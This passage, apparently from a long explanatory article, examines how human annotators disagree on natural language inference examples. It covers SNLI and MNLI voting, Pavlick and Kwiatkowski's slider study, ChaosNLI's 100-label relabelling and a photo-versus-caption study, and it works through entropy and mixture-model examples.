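# Predicting distributions of human judgements in natural language inference

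## What is natural language inference, and why does each example have one right answer?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one short text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Most current datasets have three possible answers, or labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, and neutral if it does neither. Researchers who build language-processing software use the task to test how well it understands language. MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, argued that a system cannot understand a sentence if it cannot tell what the sentence implies.

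NLI datasets usually record one label, called the gold label, as correct for each example. But people disagree on many examples. Some researchers have therefore proposed a different task, distributed NLI, in which a model predicts what share of people would choose each label.

Nearly everyone agrees on the label for some pairs. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used this premise in the instructions for their annotators (people who label data): "A woman is on a beach with her feet in the water." This premise entails "The woman is outside" and contradicts "The woman is in her living room". It is neutral towards "The woman has brown hair", because being on a beach has no bearing on hair colour.

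Other pairs are harder to label. One premise is a photo caption about a person gliding at sunrise "with a huge parachute attached to them", and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". A reader who assumes that parachutes bring people down safely may answer entailment, while another may answer neutral because the caption mentions gliding but no danger. When Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for this pair in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 50 people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. The dataset that the pair comes from lists entailment as the correct answer.

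### Entailment in logic and in ordinary reading

In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world (every complete way things could have been) where the premise is true. A single imaginable exception defeats the entailment. MacCartney gives the premise "Several airlines polled saw costs grow more than expected" and the hypothesis "Some of the companies in the poll reported cost increases". An ordinary person would accept that the hypothesis follows, but strictly it does not, because it is possible that none of the airlines reported their costs.

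The logical definition is also sometimes too broad. Korman, Mack and colleagues point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* that a contradictory premise strictly implies everything, because there is no world in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false. A text claiming both that Oswego is New York's capital and that it is not would therefore entail that El Paso is the capital of Texas. Under the same definition, "There are Algerians in Paris" would not entail "There are Algerians in France", since Paris could have come to belong to another country.

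NLI researchers have mostly used a looser definition from the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge. In this 2005 competition, 17 systems had to mark pairs of news snippets True (the text entails the hypothesis) or False. In *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006) say that a text T entails a hypothesis H when "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". The definition assumes a common understanding of language and common background knowledge.

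The organisers accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. One text describes a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have died of his wounds months later, in 1994, but the gold label is True. Another text puts the first settlements at Jakarta "perhaps as early as the 5th century AD". The hypothesis drops the "perhaps", but the gold label is still True, a judgement some readers would surely dispute.

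The challenge data still had one answer per example because the organisers deleted the examples that people disputed. The annotator who created a pair judged it first, and then a second judge labelled it independently. They agreed on about 80% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.6 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). The organisers discarded the other 20%, and one of them then removed a further 13% of the original pairs that "might have seemed controversial", which brought the total removed to about a third. Three participating teams later judged portions of the remaining data and matched the gold labels 91% to 96% of the time. High agreement is expected after that much filtering, so those figures are weak evidence of how far people agree on inferences in general.

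### Precise rules or natural judgements

The definition was controversial from the start. The programme in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005) lists a panel on "refining the task definition", and Dagan and colleagues themselves called the definition "clearly not mature yet".

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe the main dispute over the definition. In 2005 the linguists Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued that it had to be more precise, with limits on how much world knowledge an annotator may use. They also wanted annotators to distinguish between entailment proper, conventional implicature (what a particular word suggests beyond its literal content, as "but" suggests a contrast) and conversational implicature (what a listener works out from the speaker's choice of words). An example of the last kind, from Korman and colleagues, is "Most of the passengers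 in the crash last year survived". Readers conclude that some passengers died, because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have said so. The sentence would still be literally true if everyone had survived.

Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that researchers should not prescribe which inferences people may draw. He thought that annotation should feel natural to people with no training, and that language technology should model the inferences people make in practical settings, including implicatures. Both sides agreed that "inference" was a better name for the task than "entailment".

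Precise rules make it possible to say exactly which kind of reasoning a system got wrong, but someone has to write them and train annotators to apply them, and it is hard to decide what background knowledge to allow. Under the 2005 guidelines, annotators could assume that a company has a CEO, but not what Yahoo paid for the search company Overture. Most background knowledge falls somewhere between these two examples. Natural judgements are cheap to collect and closer to how people really read, but there is a risk that nobody can say exactly what the resulting labels mean. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski report that the field never formally settled the question but has clearly moved towards Manning's position. The guidelines in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) still gave the 2006 wording as the standard definition.

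Manning's view deliberately allows disagreement. Under the possible-worlds definition, if two people understand both sentences in the same way and give different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake. Under the definition of Dagan and colleagues, the answer depends on what a typical reader infers. If half of all readers draw the inference and half do not, there is no typical reader, and the definition does not settle the label. It also does not specify how likely "most likely" is, so one reader may require near certainty and another may accept an inference that is only probable, without either breaking a rule.

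Korman and colleagues would partly close this gap by changing "would infer" to "would be justified in inferring". Most readers could then be wrong about a pair. But a dataset builder still wouldn't know which half of a divided group is justified, and the people who built the large datasets of the 2010s did not try to find out.

### How five votes become one label

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Its creators, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), wrote in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* that they wanted a scheme that "assigns a single correct label to every pair". Even under strict logic, however, the right label can depend on whether the two sentences describe the same event. A sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic if both describe the same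 event, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different events. Always assuming the same event would lead to the absurd result that "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence about the appointment of a Supreme Court judge.

To fix this, they tied each pair to one scene. They showed online workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one "definitely" true of the photo (entailment), one that "might be" true (neutral) and one "definitely" false (contradiction). Workers were told to use only the caption and "what you know about the world". Each label therefore records what the worker was trying to write, and was set before anyone had judged the finished pair.

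The researchers then collected labels from four more people for each example in about a tenth of the corpus, including all the development and test examples. With the writer's label, that made five votes per example. Any label with at least three votes became the gold label, so a 3–2 vote produces the same gold label as a 5–0 vote. The parachute pair got three votes for entailment and two for neutral, so its gold label is entailment. The published files include the two neutral votes, but ordinary accuracy scoring uses only the gold label, so a model that answers "neutral" is marked wrong.

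A 3–1–1 vote also counts as a majority. For the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the gold label is neutral. Only a 2–2–1 vote leaves a pair without a gold label, which happened in about 2% of cases. Bowman and colleagues marked these pairs with a dash and left them out of their experiments.

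All five votes agreed on 58.3% of the validated pairs. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Bowman and colleagues thought the disagreement probably reflected both careless work and "the uncertainty inherent in naturalistic NLI". They still judged agreement high enough for the corpus to serve as a benchmark, and the benchmark used the single labels.

The Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI) followed the same procedure with more varied premises. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took them from ten genres of written and spoken American English, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. The paper defines an entailed hypothesis as one that is "necessarily true or appropriate" whenever the premise is true, which sounds close to the logical definition. The workers had a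 looser instruction, to write a sentence that was "definitely correct", again using what they knew about the world. The voting results were almost the same as SNLI's, with 58.2% of pairs unanimous and 1.8% without a gold label. To encourage care, the researchers labelled 1% of the validation pairs themselves and paid a $1 bonus for each match, which may also have nudged workers towards the answer they thought the researchers expected.

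No one voted on the labels of MNLI's 392,702 training examples or most of SNLI's, so their only label is the writer's. In the validated part of SNLI, the vote overturned the writer's label in 6.8% of cases and reached no majority in another 2.0%. If the unvalidated pairs are similar, adding four more people's votes would change or remove the label of nearly one in eleven.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski object to the assumption behind majority voting that people resolve uncertainty in the same way and differ only by mistake. If people resolve it in different ways, the majority label reflects only the larger group's judgement.

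### Choosing between two explanations

Abductive NLI (αNLI) uses a different format to test abduction, which is inference to the most plausible explanation. Each example in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) has two observations, one earlier and one later, and two hypotheses about what happened in between. The task is to pick the hypothesis that better links the observations. In the paper's running example, Jenny leaves a window slightly open when she goes to work and comes home to find the house in a mess. A thief getting in through the window explains the mess better than her husband coming home and closing the window.

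Formally, the right answer is the hypothesis h with the highest probability given both observations, P(h | O₁, O₂). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁), the probability of the second observation given the hypothesis and the first observation, multiplied by the probability of the hypothesis given the first observation alone. The answer therefore depends on both observations. For example, if Carl goes to a shop desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated, the best explanation has to account for what he wanted. A rude cashier would explain a random shopper's frustration, but a better explanation for Carl's is that the shop had only corn tortillas.

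The observations are the opening and ending of five-sentence stories. One group of workers wrote plausible middles, and another changed up to five words of a plausible middle to make it implausible. For each story, a filtering algorithm then kept a pair of hypotheses that a language model could not easily distinguish. The gold label comes from which worker wrote which sentence, so nobody voted on it.

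Bhagavatula and colleagues tested the labels afterwards by showing each test item to three new workers. The majority choice matched the gold label 91.4% of the time, which they reported as human accuracy. On the remaining items, roughly one in twelve, most of the new workers preferred the hypothesis written to be worse. In a sample of 1,000 items, workers found that 22.2% of the "wrong" hypotheses still made a coherent story. In those cases the gold label depends on which explanation is more plausible, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

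### Label distributions, entropy and softmax output

A dataset can keep all the annotators' votes instead of reducing them to a single gold label. The human label distribution of an example is the share of annotators who chose each label. If nᵢ people chose label i, its share is pᵢ = nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ. The distribution for the parachute pair is (0.5, 0.5, 0), in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction, whereas its gold label amounts to (1, 0, 0). A soft label is a distribution used in place of a single label as the target for training or testing a model.

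Entropy measures how evenly the votes are spread:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Labels that nobody chose contribute nothing. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees, and with three labels it reaches its maximum of log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits, when the vote splits evenly three ways. For the parachute pair:

H = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5) − (0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit

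Compare a second SNLI pair, in which the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music". Of the 100 people whom Nie and colleagues asked, 93 chose neutral and 7 entailment:

H = −(0.93 × log₂ 0.93) − (0.07 × log₂ 0.07) ≈ 0.097 + 0.269 ≈ 0.37 bits

The original five votes on this pair were three for entailment and two for neutral, exactly as for the parachute pair, so both had an entropy of 0.97 bits and a gold label of entailment. With 100 votes, one turns out to be an even split and the other a near-consensus for the opposite label. Five votes are a small sample, and they allow only these patterns:

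| Five votes | Gold label? | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | Yes | 0 |
| 4–1 | Yes | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | Yes | 0.97 |
| 3–1–1 | Yes | 1.37 |
| 2–2–1 | No | 1.52 |

Models produce distributions too. A neural classifier computes a raw score zᵢ for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This softmax output has the same form as a human label distribution, so the two are easy to compare. But the human distribution comes from counting the labels people chose, while the classifier's output comes from training, usually on targets like (1, 0, 0). These targets are the same whether the annotators were unanimous or split three to two.

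## Does disagreement disappear when more people are asked or more context is given?

People may disagree about an example because some of them made mistakes, or because it supports more than one reasonable judgement. Asking more people helps with mistakes, since errors tend to cancel out and the average moves towards the right answer. It does not help in the same way when more than one judgement is reasonable. If half of all readers are sure that a hypothesis is true and half are sure that it is false, the average of a thousand ratings will be near the middle of the scale, even though no reader chose a rating there.

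Pavlick and Kwiatkowski designed their 2019 study to distinguish these two cases. They asked whether people, left to themselves, generally resolve uncertainty in the same way. This differs from asking whether inference is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, because people could be uncertain and still agree, for example that a hypothesis is 70% likely, or they could all feel certain and give opposite answers.

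### Fifty ratings for each pair

The researchers took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, so that no single type of sentence or method of writing hypotheses would determine the results. RTE2 comes from the second Recognising Textual Entailment challenge. JOCI is a dataset of commonsense inferences, and DNC (the Diverse Natural Language Inference Collection) tests particular features of language, such as verb meanings.

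| Dataset | Source of the pairs | Example premise | Example hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE2 | Mostly news text found by search systems | An unconfirmed case involves a bat virus similar to rabies | "A case of rabies was confirmed" |
| SNLI | Photo captions, with hypotheses by online workers | "Three dogs on a sidewalk" | "There are more than one dog here" |
| MNLI | Several genres, with hypotheses by online workers | A speaker mentions having five children | "I do not have any children" |
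| JOCI | Premises from older datasets, with machine-generated hypotheses that people then edited | Charlie starts work at a new firm | "The firm is a business" |
| DNC | Mostly naturally occurring sentences, with hypotheses from templates | "Tony bent the rod" | "Tony caused the bending" |

They kept only pairs in which both sentences had at most 20 words, and tried to balance the sample across the original labels. Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then rated each pair. The raters moved a slider, instead of choosing a label, to show how likely the hypothesis was if the premise was true. The left end (−50) meant the hypothesis was definitely false, the right end (50) meant it was definitely true, and the middle meant it might or might not be true. Raters did not see the numbers. They could tick a box if a sentence made no sense.

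Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid workers $0.30 for 20 sentence pairs, so careless work was a real risk. To find careless raters, they measured how similarly every two workers ranked the pairs they had both rated. The average correlation was 0.48. They traced the most unusual correlations to 14 of the 509 workers and removed all of those workers' ratings. They also removed 37 people who had given fewer than 15 usable ratings, although putting those people back did not change the main findings. After dropping pairs with fewer than 15 remaining ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

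This filtering could have removed a few careful people with unusual views along with the careless ones. If so, it would have reduced the measured disagreement, so it is unlikely to explain the disagreement the study found.

People also use sliders differently. Some push them to the ends, and others stay near the middle. The researchers corrected for this by normalising each person's ratings within each batch of 20:

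z = (rating − that person's average in the batch) / (that person's standard deviation in the batch)

Suppose two raters both average 0, but the first rater's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the second's have a standard deviation of 40. After normalisation, a 10 from the first and a 40 from the second both become 1. However, a normalised score of 0 no longer means exactly "neutral", because it depends on which other pairs were in the batch. This matters little here, since the study compares different people's ratings of the same pair.

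### One bell curve or several

If disagreement is only noise around one true value, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski reasoned, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on that value. Harder pairs may have wider curves, but each should still have one peak. They tested this separately for every pair:

1. Set aside 10 randomly chosen ratings. The rest, 29 on average, are the training ratings.
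2. Fit a single bell curve to the training ratings.
3. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the same ratings. The fitting procedure chooses how many curves to use, and may choose only one.
4. Calculate how probable the 10 held-out ratings are under each model.

They repeated this with 10 random splits of the ratings and averaged the results. The mixture gives a rating x the probability density

p(x) = Σₖ wₖ N(x; μₖ, σₖ²)

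where N is a bell curve with mean μₖ and variance σₖ², and the weights wₖ add up to one. Each model's score is its log likelihood, the sum of log p(x) over the held-out ratings. More curves can always fit the training ratings more closely, but they only improve the score on held-out ratings if those ratings cluster in the same places.

In one of the DNC pairs with two clear peaks, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. To see how the test treats such a pair, suppose, with invented numbers, that half the raters cluster around −1 because a swat can be gentle, and half around +1 because they think force is part of the meaning. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.3. The best-fitting single bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.04.

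| Held-out rating | Density under one curve | Density under two curves |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (a typical rating) | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 0 (a rating almost nobody gives) | 0.38 | 0.005 |

The single curve is highest at 0, where there are almost no ratings. For a new rating at +1, the log density is about −1.42 under the single curve and −0.41 under the mixture of two curves, so the mixture predicts it much better. If the two clusters in the training ratings had arisen by chance, the held-out ratings would fall elsewhere and the mixture would do worse.

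In the real data, the single curve and the mixture scored about the same on most pairs, so one curve was enough and people broadly agreed. Where the scores differed, the mixture nearly always scored better. For 20% of pairs, about 100 of the 496, the mixture had a second curve with a weight above 0.2. Few pairs needed a third. The five datasets were similar, though RTE2 had the least variation and JOCI the most.

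Asking more people therefore does not remove the disagreement on a substantial minority of pairs. But the new raters came from the same pool as the old ones, so the study cannot show whether people elsewhere would split the same way.

### What a second peak means

The test assumes that noise follows a bell curve, which is not always true because a slider has ends. On an easy pair, most people may push the slider nearly all the way to the right while a few stop a little earlier. They all agree on the answer, but their ratings form a spike with a tail on one side, which two curves may fit better than one. A weight above 0.2 also doesn't indicate how far apart the two curves are. The 20% figure is best read as the share of pairs that a single bell curve describes poorly, and the share with two clearly opposed groups may be smaller.

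The threshold can also miss disagreement. If one person in ten holds a different view, a typical pair has only about three training ratings from that group. A curve fitted to those ratings would have a weight of around 0.1, so the 20% figure does not include the pair.

Two separate peaks are still much better evidence of disagreement than a split between labels. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, point out that labels can split because readers all think a hypothesis is probably true but differ on whether "probably" is enough for entailment, or because they understand the situation differently. On a slider, readers who all think the hypothesis is probably true would produce one peak between the middle and the right end, while readers who understand the situation differently could produce two.

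The peaks do not show whether there are two kinds of reader. Another pair from DNC involved the phrase "confess that", and raters seemed to disagree about how strongly it implies that the confession is true. Linguists call a verb factive if speakers who use it take the truth of what follows for granted, as they do with "know". Grove and White contrast two accounts of such verbs in *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge*. Either each use of the verb does or does not carry the assumption of truth, or the assumption is a matter of degree. On the first account, a person could read "confess that" one way today and the other way tomorrow. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's analysis compares different people's ratings, so it cannot distinguish this from a lasting difference between readers.

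In both cases, an average gives dataset builders a fair, if incomplete, summary of ratings with one wide peak, but it is misleading when there are two peaks.

### Does more context help?

People may disagree about short sentences only because they fill in the missing details differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski thought this objection was fair and ran a second experiment to test it. They took sentences from Wikipedia as premises and made each hypothesis by replacing one word with a broader or narrower term, an opposite, or another member of the same category. They used a language model to filter out substitutions that produced nonsense.

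Depending on the version of the task, raters saw only the two words, the two full sentences, or the hypothesis with the whole paragraph around the premise. The experiment was small, with about 100 pairs according to Pavlick's *NLI-variation-data*, the public release of the ratings. The researchers measured the variance of the normalised ratings and how much the mixture of curves improved the log likelihood of held-out ratings. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

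| What raters saw | Variance | Gain from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.02 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.04 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |

Disagreement rose as raters saw more context. In one example, raters who saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking" generally agreed that boating may or may not involve a picnic. When raters read a full paragraph that described boating on a particular canal and emphasised activities on the water, a larger group leaned towards contradiction and a smaller group stayed near neutral.

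Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default interpretations of isolated words. A paragraph gives them more to reason about, including what the writer is trying to say, and they may reason about it in different ways.

The researchers raise a simpler explanation themselves. Reading a paragraph takes more effort than reading two words, and tired or distracted people give noisier ratings. But they argue that effort cannot fully explain the result, because random noise should widen the distribution without creating separate peaks, and the gain from the mixture also rose.

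This answer works better for the step from words to sentences than for the one from sentences to paragraphs. The gain nearly doubled in the first step but barely changed in the second (0.21 and 0.22, not a significant difference), while the variance kept rising. The extra disagreement at paragraph level could therefore be mostly noise. Inattention also isn't always random, since raters who skim the paragraph and leave the slider near the middle could form a peak of their own.

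If reading effort were a major cause of disagreement, people should also disagree more often on long or difficult pairs. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, checked this for pairs with a neutral label. Pairs with lower agreement were slightly harder to read by a standard formula and slightly longer, averaging 118 characters against 110 in SNLI's development and test data, and 183 against 172 in the corresponding part of MNLI. The researchers called these differences marginal and inconclusive, so the results give little support to the idea that effort explains much of the disagreement on short texts.

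Studies of other labelling tasks suggest that the effect of context depends on what it adds. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked people to rate how similar two words were or how toxic an online comment was. Each person marked a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. A wide range meant the person was unsure, and ranges that did not overlap meant people disagreed. The added context was an example sentence for each word, or the comment that the rated comment replied to. This context made people surer of their own ratings in both tasks. But average disagreement between people rose slightly, by 2.1% for word similarity and 3.5% for toxicity, and neither rise was significant by the researchers' standard.

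Context increased agreement in *ConStance* (2017), a study of labelling the political stance of tweets. Two kinds of context raised the number of labels with full agreement by 15% and 10%. A short tweet often doesn't reveal its author's politics, so background on the author may supply the missing information. The type of context also affected which answer people agreed on. The majority labels from the study's six conditions all matched for only 43% of tweets.

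Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe their context experiment as exploratory, and they did not add context to the SNLI or MNLI pairs on which people had disagreed. The experiment is good evidence against the assumption that more context reliably reduces disagreement, but weak evidence that context generally increases it.

### Replacing the caption with the photo

SNLI's premises are photo captions, so researchers can give readers much more information by showing them the original photo. Judging a written hypothesis against an image is called visual entailment. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used this task to build a dataset called VariNLI-VE, with new judgements of both the text and image versions of 225 SNLI pairs whose gold label was neutral.

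The same five people judged both versions of a pair, so a difference between the versions could not come from a change of annotators. Everyone saw the text version first and the photo version later, with other items in between, to stop the photo from influencing how they read the caption. For each version they chose a label, wrote a short explanation and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. With 225 pairs, two versions and five people, this produced 2,250 annotations.

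The photos did not reduce disagreement overall. The mean entropy of the labels was 0.47 bits for text and 0.54 bits for images. The difference of 0.07 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so there may have been no change. Three of the 21 annotators were authors of the paper. Without their judgements, the difference was almost zero.

Behind these similar averages, many individual pairs changed:

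| Change from text to image | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Less disagreement | 63 |
| More disagreement | 85 |
| Same entropy above zero, but a different mix of labels | 22 |
| Unanimous both times, but for different labels | 27 |
| Same label distribution | 28 |

Riedler and colleagues describe the disagreement as restructured in the first three groups, which together make up 170 of the 225 pairs, or 76%.

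One text premise is "A man, a gun, and a dog", and the hypothesis is that a hunter is posing with his dog. All five people chose neutral because the caption does not establish that the man is a hunter, that he is posing or that the dog is his. With the photo, two stayed with neutral, two chose contradiction and one chose entailment. Those who chose contradiction thought the man was clearly shooting, not posing. The person who chose entailment focused on the hunting rather than on whether he was posing. The photo clarified some of what the caption had left open, but it also gave people more details to weigh differently.

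For another pair, the photo made no difference. In both versions, a dog is playing with a football, and the hypothesis is that the dog is happy. Three people chose neutral and two chose entailment, and each gave the same answer both times. Those who chose entailment assumed that a playing dog is most likely happy, while the others thought it hard to tell what a dog feels. They had the relevant facts but disagreed about what those facts justify.

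The annotators were also fairly confident when they disagreed. Mean confidence on unanimous pairs was 5.39 out of 6 for text and 5.41 for images, compared with 4.67 and 4.76 on pairs with a 3–2 split. If people had been guessing on the split pairs, they would probably have reported much lower confidence. The figures therefore fit better with people holding different views, though some may have misread a sentence and still felt sure.

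The choice of pairs limits how far these results apply. All of them started as neutral in SNLI, so the results may not hold for pairs that start as entailment or contradiction. The researchers also expected many labels to change, because they selected equal numbers of pairs whose image versions an earlier dataset had labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction. Most of the annotators were not native English speakers, although they rated their own reading ability highly.

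### What five annotators can show

With only five votes per pair, a single changed answer can also affect the count of 170 restructured pairs. If one person changes their answer on a unanimous pair, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.72 bits and the pair counts as restructured. Some people would probably change their answers if they judged the same text twice, but the study did not measure how often. Chance alone is unlikely to explain all the changes, because on average about 2.4 of the five votes would have to move to turn the text distribution into the image distribution.

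Small samples also understate disagreement. When Riedler and colleagues recalculated their results after removing one person's votes from each pair, mean entropy fell from 0.47 to 0.43 for text and from 0.54 to 0.50 for images, although the remaining votes were unchanged. The gap between text and images stayed nearly the same, so averaging over 225 pairs gives a reasonable comparison of the two versions, even if both entropy figures are too low.

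We can learn much less about any single pair from five votes. If 60% of all readers would choose neutral and 40% entailment, a majority of five randomly chosen readers would still choose entailment about 32% of the time. If the true split is 80% to 20%, all five will choose the more popular label about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The annotators were unanimous on 105 of the 225 text versions, but a larger group would probably have disagreed on some of those too.

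## How common is disagreement in standard inference and commonsense datasets?

Five votes are too few to show how people divide on a single example, so Nie and colleagues built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 4,645 examples from SNLI, MNLI and αNLI.

They kept the original labels instead of using a slider so that they could compare the old and new votes directly. For SNLI and MNLI pairs, annotators decided whether a statement was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. For αNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses was more likely to lead from the first observation to the second. Neither task had an "unsure" option, and uncertain annotators were instructed to choose the best category.

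### Checking annotators without relying on agreement

Dataset builders often use agreement as a measure of quality. If four annotators give one label and a fifth gives another, the builders assume the fifth was probably careless. This doesn't work in a study of disagreement, because careful annotators can also give different labels when they read a sentence pair differently. Removing the minority labels would also remove the disagreement the researchers want to measure.

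Nie and colleagues instead tested each annotator on separate examples with a clear answer. They took examples from the three training sets, collected 50 labels for each, and kept those on which more than 95% of people agreed. They used these "unanimous" examples in three ways:

1. **Entry test.** New annotators labelled five easy examples. A single mistake excluded them.
2. **Training phase.** Those who passed labelled another 10 to 12 examples and saw the correct label after each mistake. Anyone below 75% accuracy had to stop.
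3. **Hidden checks.** During the real work, each example had a 10% chance of being a unanimous one. Annotators again saw a correction after a mistake, and the system blocked anyone who fell below 75% accuracy or made four mistakes in a row.

For SNLI and MNLI, 39.9% of people failed the entry test and the later checks blocked 14.1%. The figures for αNLI were 7.4% and 1.3%. More than 1,600 people contributed to each of the three parts of the final dataset. They took a median of 10 to 13 seconds per example.

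The checks removed annotators who were guessing, but they did not remove all mistakes. Annotators' average accuracy on the unanimous NLI examples rose with practice and then levelled off at around 92%, so they still got about one in twelve of these easy examples wrong. A minority of seven or eight votes out of 100 may therefore consist entirely of mistakes, but mistakes at that rate could not produce a 50–50 split.

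As with the filtering in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study, the checks may also have removed some real disagreement, because anyone with an unusually strict idea of "definitely correct" would have been corrected repeatedly or blocked. New annotators gave similar distributions when they added another 100 labels to each of 200 randomly chosen examples per dataset, so the remaining splits were not due to who happened to take part.

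### What changed with a hundred labels

The parachute pair, with its 50–50 split, is one of several examples that Nie and colleagues print with their counts. Three others show different results of asking more people:

| Dataset | Premise or observations | Hypothesis | Old label or votes | New votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Some men go out for a drink, and at the bar is a tall blonde woman "with a fabulous face and figure to match" | The men did not appreciate her figure | 3 contradiction, 2 neutral | 56 contradiction, 44 neutral |
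| MNLI | A character sees Adrin cock two pistols | The character noticed that Adrin was getting ready to shoot | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |
| αNLI | Sadie is on a huge hike. Luckily, she pushes herself and reaches the peak | (1) She almost gave up midway, or (2) she wanted to go to the top | Hypothesis 2 | 58 for hypothesis 1, 42 for hypothesis 2 |

In the bar example, the old votes predicted the new ones fairly well. The premise praises the woman's figure without stating what the men thought of it, and people remained divided over whether that contradicts the hypothesis. In the pistol example, the old votes were similarly split, but nearly everyone in the larger group chose entailment.

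Chance can produce misleading votes like these. The headphones pair from SNLI went from a 3–2 vote for entailment to a 93–7 vote for neutral. Suppose one of the three entailment votes came from the person who wrote the hypothesis, and only 7% of other readers would choose entailment. The chance that exactly two of the other four annotators would choose it is 6 × 0.07² × 0.93², or about 2.5%. This is unlikely for any one pair, but it will happen sometimes in a development set of about 10,000 pairs.

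Overall, the most popular label changed for a substantial share of the examples:

| Source | Examples relabelled | Majority label changed | Changed labels as a share of the full development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 24.97% | 3.78% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 31.77% | 5.08% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 10.64% | 10.64% |

These percentages indicate how reliable the old labels were, not how much people disagree. The pistol pair's label changed even though 94 people agreed on the new one, and the parachute pair kept its label even though people were evenly split.

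The changes were also uneven across labels. In the MNLI pairs, entailment became the majority label for 228 more pairs, while neutral lost 138 and contradiction lost 90. In SNLI, neutral gained 136 pairs, and the other two labels lost about 70 each. Chance errors in small samples should move labels in both directions, so they probably do not explain all of the MNLI shift. Entailment's share of the individual votes on the MNLI pairs also rose, from 31% to 40%. Nie and colleagues suggest that MNLI's mix of genres may be responsible, but left the question to later work. Some writers may also have intended a hypothesis to be neutral but written something that most readers thought followed from the premise.

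### Selected pairs and whole datasets

The figures of 24.97% for SNLI and 31.77% for MNLI cover only pairs on which three of the original five annotators chose the majority label. Nie and colleagues selected these pairs deliberately. The pairs make up roughly 15% of each development set, and one would expect them to have the most disagreement and the least reliable labels. The study therefore does not show that a quarter of all SNLI labels are wrong.

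The smaller figures, 3.78% and 5.08%, are the same label changes as a percentage of the full development sets. This calculation counts the labels of all the pairs that the researchers left out as unchanged. Some of those labels would probably have changed, so the figures are best read as minimums.

In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues also collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The mean entropy was 0.31 bits, compared with 0.80 for the selected SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. A two-way split of 94–6 has an entropy of about 0.33 bits, and a 76–24 split has about 0.80 bits.

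Annotators make mistakes on about 8% of easy examples, so an average of 0.31 is roughly what we would expect if people agreed and occasionally slipped. Most of the unanimous votes in SNLI therefore probably reflect real agreement. But because the average covers 100 pairs, people could still genuinely disagree about a few of them.

Even with the pilot, the study collected no new labels for pairs with a 4–1 vote, which fall between the unanimous pairs and the selected ones. About 58% of validated pairs in SNLI and MNLI had five matching votes, and about 2% had no majority. If the selected pairs are another 15% or so, around a quarter of each dataset had a 4–1 vote. The overall rate of disagreement in both datasets is therefore still uncertain.

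αNLI gives a better estimate because Nie and colleagues relabelled its whole development set. The distribution of entropies was roughly U-shaped, with many examples near zero, many near the maximum of 1 bit for two options, and fewer in between. For a later analysis, the researchers divided the examples by entropy into five groups of roughly equal size. With only two options, each boundary corresponds to a particular split of the votes:

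| Group of αNLI examples | Entropy (bits) | Corresponding split |
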